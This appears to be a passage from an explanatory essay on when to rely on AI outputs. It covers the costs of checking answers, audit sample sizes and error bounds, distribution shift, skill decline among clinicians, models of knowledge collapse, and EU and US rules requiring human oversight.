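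The rule compares checking an answer with using it unchecked, so it doesn't show whether the model is worth using. At 98% accuracy, unchecked errors still cost an average of 100 per answer. If doing the work by hand costs only 80 per answer, including wages and errors, the company should do it by hand.

Reviewers also change some right answers to wrong ones, as the dermatologists did with CORA's advice. If they do this to one right answer in 200 and each mistake costs 5,000, the average loss is about 24 per answer, which is more than the gain of 20 at 97% accuracy.

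A warning signal can make it worthwhile to check some answers even when checking all of them would cost more than it saves. Suppose a model with 98% accuracy gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and flags 100 answers that include 12 of the errors. Checking the flagged answers costs 10,000 and prevents losses of 48,000. Checking the other 900 would cost 90,000 and prevent losses of only 32,000.

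Having to check a model's output seems to bother users a great deal. arachnemag, in *AI's Reliability Gap*, describes an Anthropic survey of 81,000 people in which the most common worry was unreliability, which included "verification burden defeating the purpose". The same essay cites a study of 100,000 software developers in which AI agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. Time spent on review may explain part of that gap, though developers may also be using AI to write code they never meant to release.

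The rule treats losses as if they averaged out over many answers. That is reasonable for a large insurer that handles thousands of small claims, but not for a small firm that one error could bankrupt. Such a firm should pay for more checking than the rule recommends.

### What an audit can establish

An organisation can estimate the error rate the rule requires by checking a random sample of the model's answers on its own work. Suppose reviewers check 300 answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. When reviewers find no errors, dividing 3 by the number of answers checked gives this upper limit approximately.

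The upper bound rises to about 1.6% with one error in 300, 2.1% with two, and 2.6% with three. A company with the costs in the table could therefore stop checking every answer if the audit found two errors or fewer, because the bound would be below 2.5%.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 answers gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.25%. Audits are also impractical for ruling out very rare but disastrous errors. Showing that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 answers would take about 30,000 checks without finding one.

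The bound applies only to the model, instructions, tools and mix of work that the reviewers sampled. Suppose 90% of an insurer's claims are simple, with an error rate of 0.2%, and the rest are complex, with an error rate of 6%. The overall error rate is 0.78%. If the share of complex claims grows to half, the overall rate rises to 3.1%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Durán describes a case of this kind from outside AI. The Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Successful Ariane 4 flights could not have ruled out this failure, however many there had been.

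Changing the model can also invalidate an audit, and a provider may update a model without the customer noticing. Princeton's *Key Findings* recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to catch silent degradation. Small, regular samples work fairly well for this. If the error rate jumps to 5%, checking 20 random answers a week gives a 64% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. One error wouldn't prove that the rate had risen, but it would be a reason to take a larger sample.

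### Conditions for relying on a model

These arguments suggest six conditions for relying on a model. Few uses meet all of them, but meeting one very well can make up for meeting another poorly. A formally checked proof, for example, needs no warning signal from the model that wrote it.

It is more reasonable to rely on a model when its error rate has been measured on the task at hand. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when outside researchers tested it. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. By contrast, developers of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease tested it on 900 patients against targets set in advance. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, with no specialist reviewing the images. Missing about one case in eight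 may be acceptable where the alternative is no eye test, but it is less acceptable where a specialist is available.

The best evidence that a model's warning signal can help decide which cases need more human checking comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, which used image-recognition software, not generative AI. The software's risk score helped decide whether one radiologist or two read each scan. According to Sánchez, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the radiologists' workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, so the lighter checking doesn't seem to have missed more of them.

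Language-model agents are often worse at signalling trouble. In a test that arachnemag describes, agents solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the necessary information. When the researchers removed some of it, so that the agents had to notice what was missing and ask for it, they solved 4% to 24%. The best newer model reached about 29%.

An independent check should make different mistakes from the model and test for the right thing. On a benchmark of programming tasks, an agent running Claude Fable 5 scored 72.6% for working code but only 29% for secure code. A company that tested only whether the code worked would have accepted many programs with security flaws.

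Audits can't rule out rare disasters, so it is often easier to limit the damage or make it reversible. A company can let an agent issue refunds of up to $50, save messages as drafts, or work on a copy of a database. Many companies seem to do something similar. A study that arachnemag cites found that 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

It is more reasonable to rely on a model when someone is answerable for its errors, because people who don't pay for errors have less reason to look for them. For the company whose model is 97% accurate, checking costs 100 and prevents an expected loss of 120. If its clients bear four-fifths of each loss, checking saves the company only 24, so it won't check unless a contract, regulator or court makes it responsible for the rest.

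It is more reasonable to rely on a model when people can still check its answers, but reviewers may stop practising the skills they need once a model takes over most of their work. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models may reliably produce true statements but have no access to the reasons those statements are well founded. If people also stop working through the reasons, there may soon be nobody who can tell when an answer is badly founded.

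### Evidence that skills decline

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, where doctors had started using image-recognition AI, not generative AI, to highlight possible growths on the video screen. Sánchez reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards.

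The drop is large, but the study compared two periods without randomising anyone. The patients may have differed between the periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Sánchez classes the result as a signal from a single study that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

Even if the whole drop was due to AI, patients could still be better off overall. In two randomised trials, similar AI raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If doctors gain that much with AI and lose 6 points without it, the average detection rate rises when AI is available in more than roughly 30% to 40% of procedures. This calculation is only a rough guide because it combines studies from different hospitals, and many of the extra growths found were small. The loss of skill would matter most when the system is down or misses something.

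Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance with and without AI. A hospital can do this at little risk to patients by having doctors record their own conclusions on some cases before they see the model's. This keeps the doctors in practice and lets the hospital notice early if their skills decline.

### Models of declining shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a 2026 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, examines whether a whole society could lose knowledge in this way. In its model, people who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. For instance, a doctor who investigates an odd case may publish it. When AI gives good advice on individual cases, people have less reason to make that effort. Each person's decisions improve at first, but shared knowledge grows more slowly. If the advice is accurate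 enough and people cut back their effort enough, shared knowledge eventually disappears.

Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* describes a different mechanism, in which people can learn from the full range of human knowledge or, more cheaply, from AI that mostly repeats common views. In the main version of Peterson's model, making the AI option 20% cheaper leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they are with no discount.

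Both results depend on their assumptions, and neither is a forecast. AI can add to shared knowledge, as the new proofs in mathematics show, and it could make rare knowledge easier to find. People who notice that everyone else relies on the same common answers may benefit from looking elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people learn make a collapse less likely. Both results are most convincing for knowledge that people produce only as a by-product of their work, such as a mechanic's understanding of why a certain machine fails. That knowledge may go unrecorded if nobody has to diagnose the machine any more.

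### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use them must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, including hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys. Most everyday use of a chatbot falls outside the high-risk category.

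In the US, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. California has gone further for health insurance, where since January 2025 a physician or other qualified professional, not AI alone, must make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

Courts have mostly applied rules that predate generative AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Someone who cites an invented case can't avoid that duty by blaming the software.

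These rules make clear who is responsible, but none sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. An employer can measure the share its reviewers do catch by planting known errors among the outputs, counting how many the reviewers find, and removing the rest before anyone acts on them.
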